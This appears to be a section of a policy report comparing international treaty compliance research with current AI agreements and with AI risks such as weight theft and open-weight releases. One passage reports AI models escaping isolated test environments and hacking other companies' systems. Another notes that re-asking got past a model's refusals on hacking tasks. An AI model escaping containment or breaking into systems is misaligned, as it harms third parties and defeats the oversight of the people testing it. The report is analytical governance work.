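Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that states rarely break treaties on purpose. They assumed that governments tend to comply, but admitted that no statistics could prove or refute this. Officials save time by following an agreed rule instead of weighing its pros and cons again. Their government also helped shape the treaty to suit its interests, and they generally feel that they ought to obey the law.

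Chayes and Chayes attribute states' noncompliance mainly to unclear wording, lack of capacity and the time that social and economic change takes. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption. Experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not report fully without technical help. On this view, clarification, discussion and assistance will usually achieve more than sanctions, which are expensive and hard to organize.

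Vague wording can also lead a state to test how much a treaty allows. The 1972 American–Soviet treaty on missile defence required certain radars to be "on the periphery of the national territory". The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, which was arguably permissible, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built another about 700 kilometres inside. Some observers thought the earlier American silence had encouraged it.

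Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that high compliance proves little, because states choose treaties they can easily keep. They imagine school orchestras that rehearse less after budget cuts but make about as few mistakes as those in a rival district that made no cuts. The orchestras that rehearse less may be playing easier music. They use "depth" to mean how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, and argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement.

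In the model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. Each would gain by keeping its own tariff high while the other cut. As the agreed cut gets larger, this temptation grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. With the model's numbers, the threat of retaliation for two periods is enough to support a 5 per cent cut. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

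Oil tankers are the most useful example. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but discharges were several times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Ports could detain or turn away a ship without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost the operator about $20,000. Almost every owner complied, although the tanks were expensive and reduced the cargo a ship could carry.

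This supports access conditions, but the rule also became much easier to check. An inspector can see a ballast tank in port, whereas few people witness a discharge in mid-ocean. The tanker case therefore supports requiring visible equipment as much as it supports punishing owners who lack it.

Nearly every government accepted the demanding standard in the health regulations, but failure to meet it carried no penalty, so the regulations do not contradict Downs and colleagues. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, separates an agreement's legal form from how much change it demands and from its arrangements for monitoring and punishment. States can give up one of these to get another. In the health regulations, they kept the binding form and demanding content but left out enforcement. In the nuclear security Amendment, they left out enforcement and also weakened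 the content with a qualifier. The money-laundering rules are not legally binding, but they have demanding content and outside review.

The tariff model also fits preparedness imperfectly. Preparedness is a weakest-link problem, in which shared protection depends on the least prepared state, so a state that values that protection has less need of threats than of assurance that others will do their part. The record on health standards supports Chayes and Chayes's explanation of why poor states fail to comply, while the lapses of rich states better support the argument of Downs and colleagues.

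Chayes and Chayes are least convincing on how much non-compliance a treaty can tolerate. They compare treaties to American motorways, where the police accept that the average driver goes perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit. This comparison is sensible for greenhouse gases, where the total matters, but it is a poor guide to preventing nuclear theft, because good security on average does not protect the worst-guarded store.

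### Statistical studies of treaties

Larger samples can separate some of the features that eight cases cannot. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman summarize their review of 224 quantitative studies, which found that only trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall.

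Among treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature linked to better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties from larger negotiating forums tended to have weaker effects, perhaps because negotiators softened the text to reach consensus.

These results fit the table but should be read with some caution because of the method. The reviewers combined studies of very different outcomes by converting each result into a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its uncertainty. A small effect in a large dataset can therefore count for more than a large effect in a small one. Treaties with real enforcement may also deal with easier problems or have keener members. The finding on transparency does not prove that publishing results is useless.

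The timing of policy changes also makes a treaty's effect hard to measure. *Before ratification* argues that states sometimes change their policies early to encourage partners to ratify, so studies that begin at ratification miss part of the effect. Poirier and Hoffman similarly found larger effects when researchers measured from signature.

Compliance can also be a misleading measure of success. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* gives the example of Russia, whose emissions target under the Kyoto climate protocol used 1990 as its baseline. The Soviet economy collapsed soon afterwards, so Russia's emissions had fallen hugely before it did anything for the climate. Members of the whaling convention once kept fully to their quotas while whale numbers crashed, because the quotas were too high. Measuring compliance can also hide progress. A country that doubled its laboratory capacity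 after 2005 but still fell short of Annex 1 counts as a failure in the health record.

### The case for permissive clauses

Permissive wording may bring in states that would refuse a firm duty, give governments time to learn what works, and make a stricter rule easier to adopt later. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* shows why such wording can appeal even to people who want binding law. It argues that every state should be required to make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders, because a gap in one state weakens protection for all. But it expects governments to have trouble agreeing on any new duty under the BWC or Resolution 1540, so the realistic alternative to a clause that encourages screening may be to have no clause.

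Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that a treaty must sacrifice depth to gain breadth only if every member has to adopt the same policy. The argument about membership depends on that trade-off. Suppose eleven countries, ranked from cleanest to dirtiest, vote on a single pollution limit. If all of them join, the sixth country's preferred limit wins. If only the five cleanest join, the third country's stricter limit wins. But if each country can have its own limit, a reluctant member can join without loosening anyone else's.

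A common minimum brings back part of the trade-off because it applies to every state, although stricter states may exceed it. Drafters could avoid this by setting a lower minimum for reluctant states, but that would defeat the purpose in a weakest-link problem.

Evidence on why states stay out of treaties is more encouraging for binding standards. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, studied more than 200 global environmental treaties. Fewer states ratified treaties with specific duties, but monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect on ratification. Substantially more states joined treaties that offered assistance, and dispute settlement procedures also increased participation.

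That study covers only completed treaties, from which negotiators may already have removed any enforcement that governments would not accept. Spilker and Koubi, who also worked on it, found in a separate study of 162 countries that "hard" environmental treaties did deter ratification. If the hard treaties also set more specific duties, those duties may explain both results. Offering money therefore looks like a better way to widen membership than promising not to check compliance.

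People have long hoped that soft rules will harden later. Chayes and Chayes describe the usual method as starting with weak obligations, a "low obligational ante", and strengthening them as experience grows, but the results have been mixed.

| First step | What followed |
|---|---|
| Air pollution convention, 1979 | Limits on sulphur in 1985 and on nitrogen oxides in 1988 |
| Ozone convention, 1985 | Agreement in 1987 to halve the use of certain chemicals, and in 1990 to end it |
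| Voluntary aviation assessments, mid-1990s | Compulsory audits from 1999 |
| Tobacco convention, 2003 | Protocol on illicit trade in 2012, in force from 2018 |
| BWC yearly declarations, 1986 | Still only a political commitment |
| BWC national contact points, 2006 | "should designate" in 2006; "are encouraged" in the 2025 draft |
| Voluntary external health evaluations, 2016 | Still voluntary after the 2024 amendments |

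The wording on BWC contact points became softer over nineteen years, even though naming an official requires very little. Another voluntary instrument, the WHO's code on recruiting health workers from abroad, also achieved little. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports that, four years after the code's adoption, most of the people interviewed in four rich countries saw no significant policy change resulting from it. Researchers had heard much the same eleven months after adoption.

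The ozone agreements are the favourite success story, but they had unusual advantages. Scientists agreed within a few years on the damage the chemicals did, and richer members promised to help developing countries with the costs. Downs and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the 1987 protocol mostly formalised cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. If so, the rule became binding partly because complying with it had become cheap. The same may not happen with standards for laboratories or guards.

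Aviation is better evidence for learning, because national authorities asked for compulsory audits soon after the voluntary ones had found problems. The BWC declarations have produced information for almost forty years, but few governments read it, and any party can block a stricter rule. A permissive clause seems more likely to become binding if somebody is responsible for collecting and publishing the results, and if the parties have set a date for reconsidering it under a voting rule that gives no single state a veto.

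## What existing AI agreements require of states and companies

Most international agreements on artificial intelligence are political commitments, and companies rather than states made some of the most specific ones. The main exception is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024 and opened for signature that September. The Council is a human rights organization with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. Countries outside Europe can also join the treaty.

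The Convention is meant to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. That aim applies more directly to biased welfare decisions or police face recognition than to stolen models or cyberattacks by AI agents. But several of its duties concern testing, security and oversight, and a country would also need these to prepare for such thefts and attacks.

### The Convention's verbs and qualifiers

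The Convention uses "shall" almost throughout, but usually adds words that let each state decide how much to do.

| Subject | Wording | What a state must do |
|---|---|---|
| General duty (Article 1) | "shall adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" | Have some measures, which may be ones it already has |
| Reliability (Article 12) | "shall take, as appropriate, measures to promote" reliability, which "could include" security requirements | Something, but not necessarily anything on security |
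| Test environments (Article 13) | "is called upon to enable, as appropriate" | Nothing |
| Risk management (Article 16) | "shall adopt or maintain measures" to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks | Have measures that include monitoring and documentation |
| Testing before first use (Article 16) | "require, where appropriate" | Require tests when it thinks them appropriate |
| Bans (Article 16) | "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses | Consider the question |
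| Oversight (Article 26) | "shall establish or designate one or more effective mechanisms" | Have an independent overseer with the necessary powers, expertise and resources |

The phrase "adopt or maintain" greatly softens these duties. A government that thinks its laws on privacy, discrimination and product safety already cover AI can keep them and pass nothing new. Other governments may doubt that the old laws are enough, but the Convention sets no standard for judging those laws.

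Article 16 is more useful than the Biological Weapons Convention's general duty to take necessary measures, because it lists what risk management should involve. A state that never monitored the AI systems its ministries used would have trouble showing that it had complied. But the article does not specify how dangerous a system must be before it must be tested, who should test it, or what result is good enough.

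The duty on oversight comes closest to a binding minimum standard, because outsiders could check whether an overseer is independent and has the necessary expertise. A ministry that both buys AI systems and investigates complaints about them would not be independent, and an office with two lawyers and no engineers would probably lack the expertise. However, an overseer that met this standard would be checking compliance with a human rights treaty, so it might not know how to respond if a company lost control of a model.

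States may not make reservations to the Convention, apart from one for federal countries. With wording this loose, few would need to.

### Companies, security agencies and research

The Convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For all other companies, a state need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the Convention's purpose. It can do so by applying the Convention's main principles and duties to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". The state must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change the declaration at any time.

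In the negotiations that led to this compromise, the United States and some other countries wanted the treaty to cover the private sector only where a state opted in, while the European Union wanted it to cover companies as well as governments. Under the final text, no party can ignore companies altogether, but a government that chooses "other appropriate measures" can argue that guidance and voluntary pledges are enough. Companies develop nearly all the most capable models, so the treaty's most important clause for those models is also one of its most permissive.

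The declaration resembles a notice of difference in aviation, but under the Convention a company does not lose access to other countries if its government chooses the looser option.

Two further exemptions cover much of the work that a safety standard would need to govern. The treaty excludes national defence entirely. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although they are expected to follow international law and respect democratic institutions in doing so. A government that regards a powerful model as a strategic asset could try to claim one of these exemptions for much of the model's development.

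The Convention also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It is unclear whether this exemption covers a model that a company uses for its own research and never sells. A state could read the exemption narrowly and require safeguards for such a model, or it could decide that the treaty requires none until the model goes on sale.

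### Reports and ratification

Each party must report within two years of joining, and "periodically thereafter", on how it is applying the Convention. The parties will decide the format of the reports and how to handle them. Reporting is legally binding, unlike the yearly declarations on biological facilities, but states assess their own compliance and no outside experts visit. Parties that disagree over the Convention are to negotiate or use another peaceful method of their choice, and the Convention sets no penalty for a breach.

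The Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect about three months after the fifth. If the fifth arrived on 10 January, the Convention would take effect on 1 May, and the first reports could come as late as two years after that. AI companies would probably release several generations of models in the meantime.

The Convention had ten signatories on the first day, including the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine were among those that followed in 2025. Signing only requires a state to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Nobody ratified the Convention in its first year. The United States signed under President Biden, but his successor told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the country opposed global regulation of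 AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). American ratification therefore looks very unlikely for now.

### What companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies accepted a more demanding set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more joined later. The signatories include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu.

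Each company agreed to assess the severe risks of its most capable models and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If it could not keep a risk below its threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". That is a stronger promise than any state makes in the Framework Convention. But each company sets its own thresholds and can revise any it finds inconvenient. Governments similarly set their own emissions targets under the Paris Agreement.

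No one is designated under the Commitments to judge compliance. Companies should explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing their models, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply with this provision by saying so. A company that breaks its promises faces no penalty beyond any embarrassment from public criticism.

The only firm deadline was for each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By March 2025, the evaluation group METR had found published policies from 12 of the 20 signatories. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, issued only a draft at the time of the summit. It promised a final version within three months and published it in August.

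A dispute over Google shows how loose wording protects a company after the deadline has passed. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but took more than a month to publish a detailed account of its safety tests. That August, 60 British MPs accused it of breaking the Commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. Both positions were arguable because the Commitments promise public transparency but do not require a company to publish its results by the day of release. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

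Competition also affects whether these promises last. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It said it would announce any such change and make it only if the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully. Similarly, an airline in Kunreuther and Heal's model has less reason to screen bags when its partner does not. A promise that every company had to keep would weaken that justification.

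### Summit declarations and the United Nations

At the Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said they would work on common thresholds for severe risks, aiming to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris declaration contained no such thresholds, and the United States and the United Kingdom still declined to sign it.

The latest summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. About ninety countries and international organizations, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, endorsed its declaration. The declaration deals mainly with access to AI, skills, economic growth and the sharing of useful tools. It describes its initiatives as voluntary, so a government that endorsed it and did nothing would not breach any obligation.

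Companies also made new commitments in New Delhi to share aggregated information on how people use AI and to improve testing in different languages. Both are useful, but neither strengthens the promises from Seoul on severe risks. Between Seoul and New Delhi, the summits gained participants and lost most of their content on preparedness. The host governments' priorities also changed, so wider participation may not have caused the loss. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

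The United Nations has concentrated on providing information about AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report on what researchers know about AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The report may inform policy but may not prescribe it. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

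The same resolution set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The co-chairs summarize the discussions, but the dialogue does not adopt rules. Neither the panel nor the dialogue covers military uses.

An annual report could still help, because the panel is responsible for analysing research on AI, while nobody is responsible for analysing the declarations on biological facilities. But the panel cannot demand information from companies or governments, and it does not rate countries.

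### An incident channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which have the most capable models, have begun to talk directly about AI. According to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), they set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which uses the Trump administration's name for AI, during President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council announced the same two steps in almost the same words, but called the technology AI.

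Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the US-China summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought it important that the two countries were setting up groups that could stop a problem from escalating. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) stress the need for regular contact before an emergency in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. That seems right, since officials who have never spoken may not know whether to trust an alarming message at short notice.

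In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more detail. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported a plan to share methods for testing models at talks in Shenzhen and to open a direct line for warnings about serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert.

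The International Health Regulations provide for national focal points to communicate about disease outbreaks, and give states a procedure for deciding which outbreaks to report. An AI incident channel without such details may still work between two governments that want it to. But a government that kept quiet about a serious incident could claim it wasn't serious enough to report.

Trump and Xi also discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the decision to launch a large operation. An oral account from one side is a poor substitute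 for a written text, and Bessent's does not explain how either country would check the other's armed forces.

### European law and the White House Accord

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and stricter duties on developers of those that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, though the developer may contest the classification.

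Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that a company should have: internal controls on its models, a team to check that those controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

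| Question | EU duties on models with systemic risk | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | "shall" | "should" |
| Qualifier | Security must be "adequate"; incident reports must come "without undue delay" | Each company writes its own internal standards |
| Level and date | Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attack; since August 2025 for new models, from August 2027 for older ones | Team and auditor by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
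| Who judges | The European Commission | An auditor hired by the company, and a committee of its board |
| What follows a failure | A fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | No stated penalty |

The EU's duties apply to any company that offers its model in the European market, wherever the company is based, so they work partly as a condition of access to that market. An American or Chinese developer can avoid them by staying out of Europe, but it would lose many customers. The Commission could not fine model developers until 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly it will use that power. Its November 2025 proposal to simplify the Act would have delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, but not these duties on models.

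A code of practice published in July 2025 gives specific numbers for some of the Act's vague terms. A company that signs it must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, and a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model, within five days. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it complies with the Act.

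The Accord is not legally binding. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Amazon and Microsoft both signed at Seoul but did not sign the Accord.

At first the Accord had no dates either. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments that the administration published after meeting the companies in early December. By 31 December, each company is to form its safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance.

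These dates make the Accord easier to check. Anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, and a company that has not will have to explain why. But Stan points out that the Accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits. None of the five commitments requires a company to publish the results. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive a critical report two years later and still have met every deadline.

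Each company also sets its own minimum standards. Six companies could adopt six different minimums, and knowing the strictest would not help anyone judge the weakest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, which is a fair question even though her own firm sells such assessments. An aviation auditor uses the same list of questions in every country and does not depend on the airline for its next contract. The Accord's timetable does not yet provide an equivalent.

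### Capacities that no agreement requires

The European rules and the Accord put most of their duties on companies. The Framework Convention puts its duties on states, but mostly lets them decide what those duties involve. No international agreement on AI lists capacities that every government must build by a certain date, as Annex 1 to the health regulations does.

The European Union comes nearest, for its 27 members. The AI Act required each of them to name supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025 and to give them enough permanent staff with a thorough understanding of AI. Many missed the deadline. These authorities mainly supervise particular uses of AI, such as recruitment software, because the Commission alone enforces the duties on general-purpose models. A member state can therefore meet its obligations without being able to assess a powerful model itself.

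Some governments have chosen to build that ability. The United Kingdom set up an institute to test advanced models in 2023, and in November 2024 ten members, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched an international network of such institutes. But none of the agreements above requires a government to keep an institute open, employ a given number of specialists or have access to enough computing power to run its own tests.

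The AI Act obliges developers to protect their most capable models from theft, and the code of practice has them specify which attackers they are defending against. The IAEA's nuclear security recommendations assign the task of defining the threat to the state, on the reasonable view that a government knows more about foreign spies than a company does. No AI agreement requires a government to define the threat, test a company's defences or warn the company when an intelligence service is trying to break in.

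Existing AI agreements do not require every state to have an office that can receive a warning about a dangerous AI incident at any hour and get someone to act on it. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime requires each party to designate a contact point that is available 24 hours a day, seven days a week, and to ensure that trained and equipped staff are available. The Council's 2024 convention on AI has no such article.

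## Which AI risks depend on the least careful state

A country with no AI developer and no large data centre cannot lose a powerful model to thieves, however careless its government is. But the same government could fail to report a dangerous fault in a model used worldwide. Treaty drafters therefore need to know which AI hazards any state could cause and which only a handful could.

### Theft of model weights

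A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run the model without its developer's safeguards. If several companies hold equally powerful models, the risk of theft depends on the least secure company or country that holds such weights, as it does for nuclear material.

RAND, an American research institute, ranks defences from level 1, which stops amateurs, to level 5, which might stop the world's most capable spies. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached level 3, which stops criminal gangs and disloyal staff. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at about level 3, and the speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, puts most of them between levels 2 and 3. On either estimate, a determined foreign intelligence service could probably steal from any of them. Raising the worst company to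 the level of the best would keep out more criminals but not the strongest states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues only published a first version of a level 5 standard, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026.

A rival can also gain much of a model's ability without taking its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Research ideas can leak too, and RAND considers them harder to protect than weights. A security standard for weights would not prevent distillation or leaks of research ideas.

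### One mistaken release

Some developers deliberately publish their models' weights. Whether the weights of a dangerous model are published then depends on the capable developer most willing to publish, who need not be careless or selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that well-meaning actors who each follow their own judgement will act too often.

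Suppose publishing a model would do one unit of net harm, and each developer estimates the effect with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is one unit. Each developer then has a 15.9 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publishing would do good. If N developers decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − 0.159)ᴺ.

| Developers able to publish | Chance that at least one does |
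|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The developers' average judgement is correct in every row, but the most optimistic developer determines the outcome. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few could do little harm, imported a dozen or two, and nobody could undo the introduction.

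Developers could correct for the unilateralist's curse by acting only when their estimate is strongly favourable. In one version of the model, the best threshold for acting rises from zero for a single developer to 0.54 units for two and 1 unit for four. But each developer would have to know how many others could publish, and trust them to be equally strict.

The table probably exaggerates how fast the risk grows, because real developers read the same research and tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, the chance would stay at 16 per cent no matter how many developers there were. On the other hand, the model assumes that everyone acts for the common good, whereas a company may also publish to win customers.

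*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends independent action and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors admit that history does not clearly support deferring to the group. Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic member decides, so a larger group is more likely to block a good proposal by mistake. Giving every state a veto over releases would replace the risk of mistakenly allowing harmful releases with the risk of mistakenly blocking good ones.

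### How far open-weight models trail

The number of developers able to publish a dangerous model depends on how quickly others catch up with the leaders. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the research group Epoch AI have measured this for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their estimates appear in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

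| Who measured | Ability | Models or date | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | Released January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January–May 2026 | About 4 months |

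The estimates use different methods, so it is unclear whether the gap is closing, but all are under a year. A four-month lag is also less reassuring when models improve quickly. Epoch AI compares a lag of this size to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

One of AISI's tests is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, stalled around the eleventh step. That summer NIST (2026), the American standards agency, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights were due for release in July. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network has no active defenders, so this does not show that the model could break into an actively defended one.

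Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them, watch how people use them or ban criminals from using them. Refusals give little protection. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a hacking task, AISI asked again a few times. A long run on the simulated network cost about $1.19 with that model and $85 with a closed model about as old as the ones V4-Pro matched on shorter tasks. Criminals can use published weights wherever they can rent chips, so other countries' safety depends partly on the police in those places.

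Open weights also help defenders. Hospitals and banks can run a model on their own machines without sending private data to its developer, and researchers can study how it works. AISI is concerned that defenders have only a few months to prepare before attackers can get models with today's best hacking abilities and no safeguards.

No single government can lengthen that period much. In July 2026, the Trump administration was considering a ban on open models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). An American ban would not bind DeepSeek or Z.ai, the Chinese makers of the leading open models in AISI's tests. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments, but they let it set its own risk thresholds.

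### The case for starting with a few states

Training the most capable models takes more computing power than most countries have. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

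Belfield argues that international rules can concentrate on five to ten companies. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers, whereas each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. If Belfield is right, a strict agreement between the United States and China would do more for safety than a vague one among 190 governments.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that Anthropic's models also got out of internal testing and hacked other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American and among the richest companies in the field, so the least careful developer is not necessarily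 in a poor country with no regulator.

A leading state with loose rules can also make other states less careful. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that governments drop safety rules because they fear losing a race, although the leads they win disappear within months. In Abiri's figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. All sides then face the same dangerous abilities with weaker safeguards. This pressure comes from rivals close to the lead, so a binding minimum among them would remove most of it.

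It is harder to say how long so few states will matter. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, about a third of the country's computing power, though the true figure could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The middle estimate implies a Chinese total of about 2 million, not much more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI alone was using, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). American companies have far more chips, yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by only seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen, according to Epoch AI.

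Other countries are now building large data centres, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India and South Korea. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will hold about 11 per cent of AI computing power by the end of the decade, roughly China's share today but split among many governments. Some of these sites may also store copies of American models, which would give thieves more places to try to steal them.

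Belfield's argument also depends on AI progress continuing to require enormous, visible computing projects. Better algorithms, or methods of training one model across many small sites, would weaken it. Epoch AI estimates that models running on consumer hardware already match the capability of a leading model within about a year. An agreement between two states could therefore work well at first but cover too few states within a few years. The nuclear security Amendment took almost eleven years to enter into force, so drafters should provide for additional states before those states matter.

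### Warnings and software repairs

Whether a hidden incident is a weakest-link problem depends on where it happens. One honest report can alert everyone to a dangerous fault in a model used in fifty countries, but if the fault appears inside a company's own laboratory, only that company or its government may be able to warn others.

The Hugging Face breach fell between these cases. Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If a company in OpenAI's position had kept quiet, the victim might not have learned who was responsible. Public records are a weak safeguard against such silence. The OECD's incident monitor draws on press articles, as in OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft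 by Chinese Firms* (2026), so it cannot list an incident that no journalist has heard about.

Finding software flaws is close to a best-shot problem, like inventing a vaccine. One capable team can find a flaw, the software's maker can fix it, and everyone can install the fix. Research on making models safer is similar, since one laboratory can publish a method that all the others use. A permissive clause would do little harm in either case.

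Faster discovery of security flaws can make users who are slow to install fixes less safe for a time. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, after the developers published the fixes but before users received them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports the objection that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A hospital that has not installed a fix mainly endangers itself and its patients, although attackers may also use its computers to reach others.

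### Where the nuclear and biological comparisons fail

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The most common objections to the comparison in these works are that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement on the danger of AI. Published AI model weights have no close nuclear equivalent, because people anywhere can copy them, which is impossible with plutonium.

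Some nuclear safeguards would work better for AI than others. Counting the containers in a plutonium store can reveal a theft, but counting doesn't help with model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. One stolen copy can also be duplicated thousands of times. Counting chips is more promising, though they emit no radiation for inspectors to detect. Hatz cites Baker's argument that checks on hardware could make verifying an AI treaty about as manageable as past nuclear arms control.

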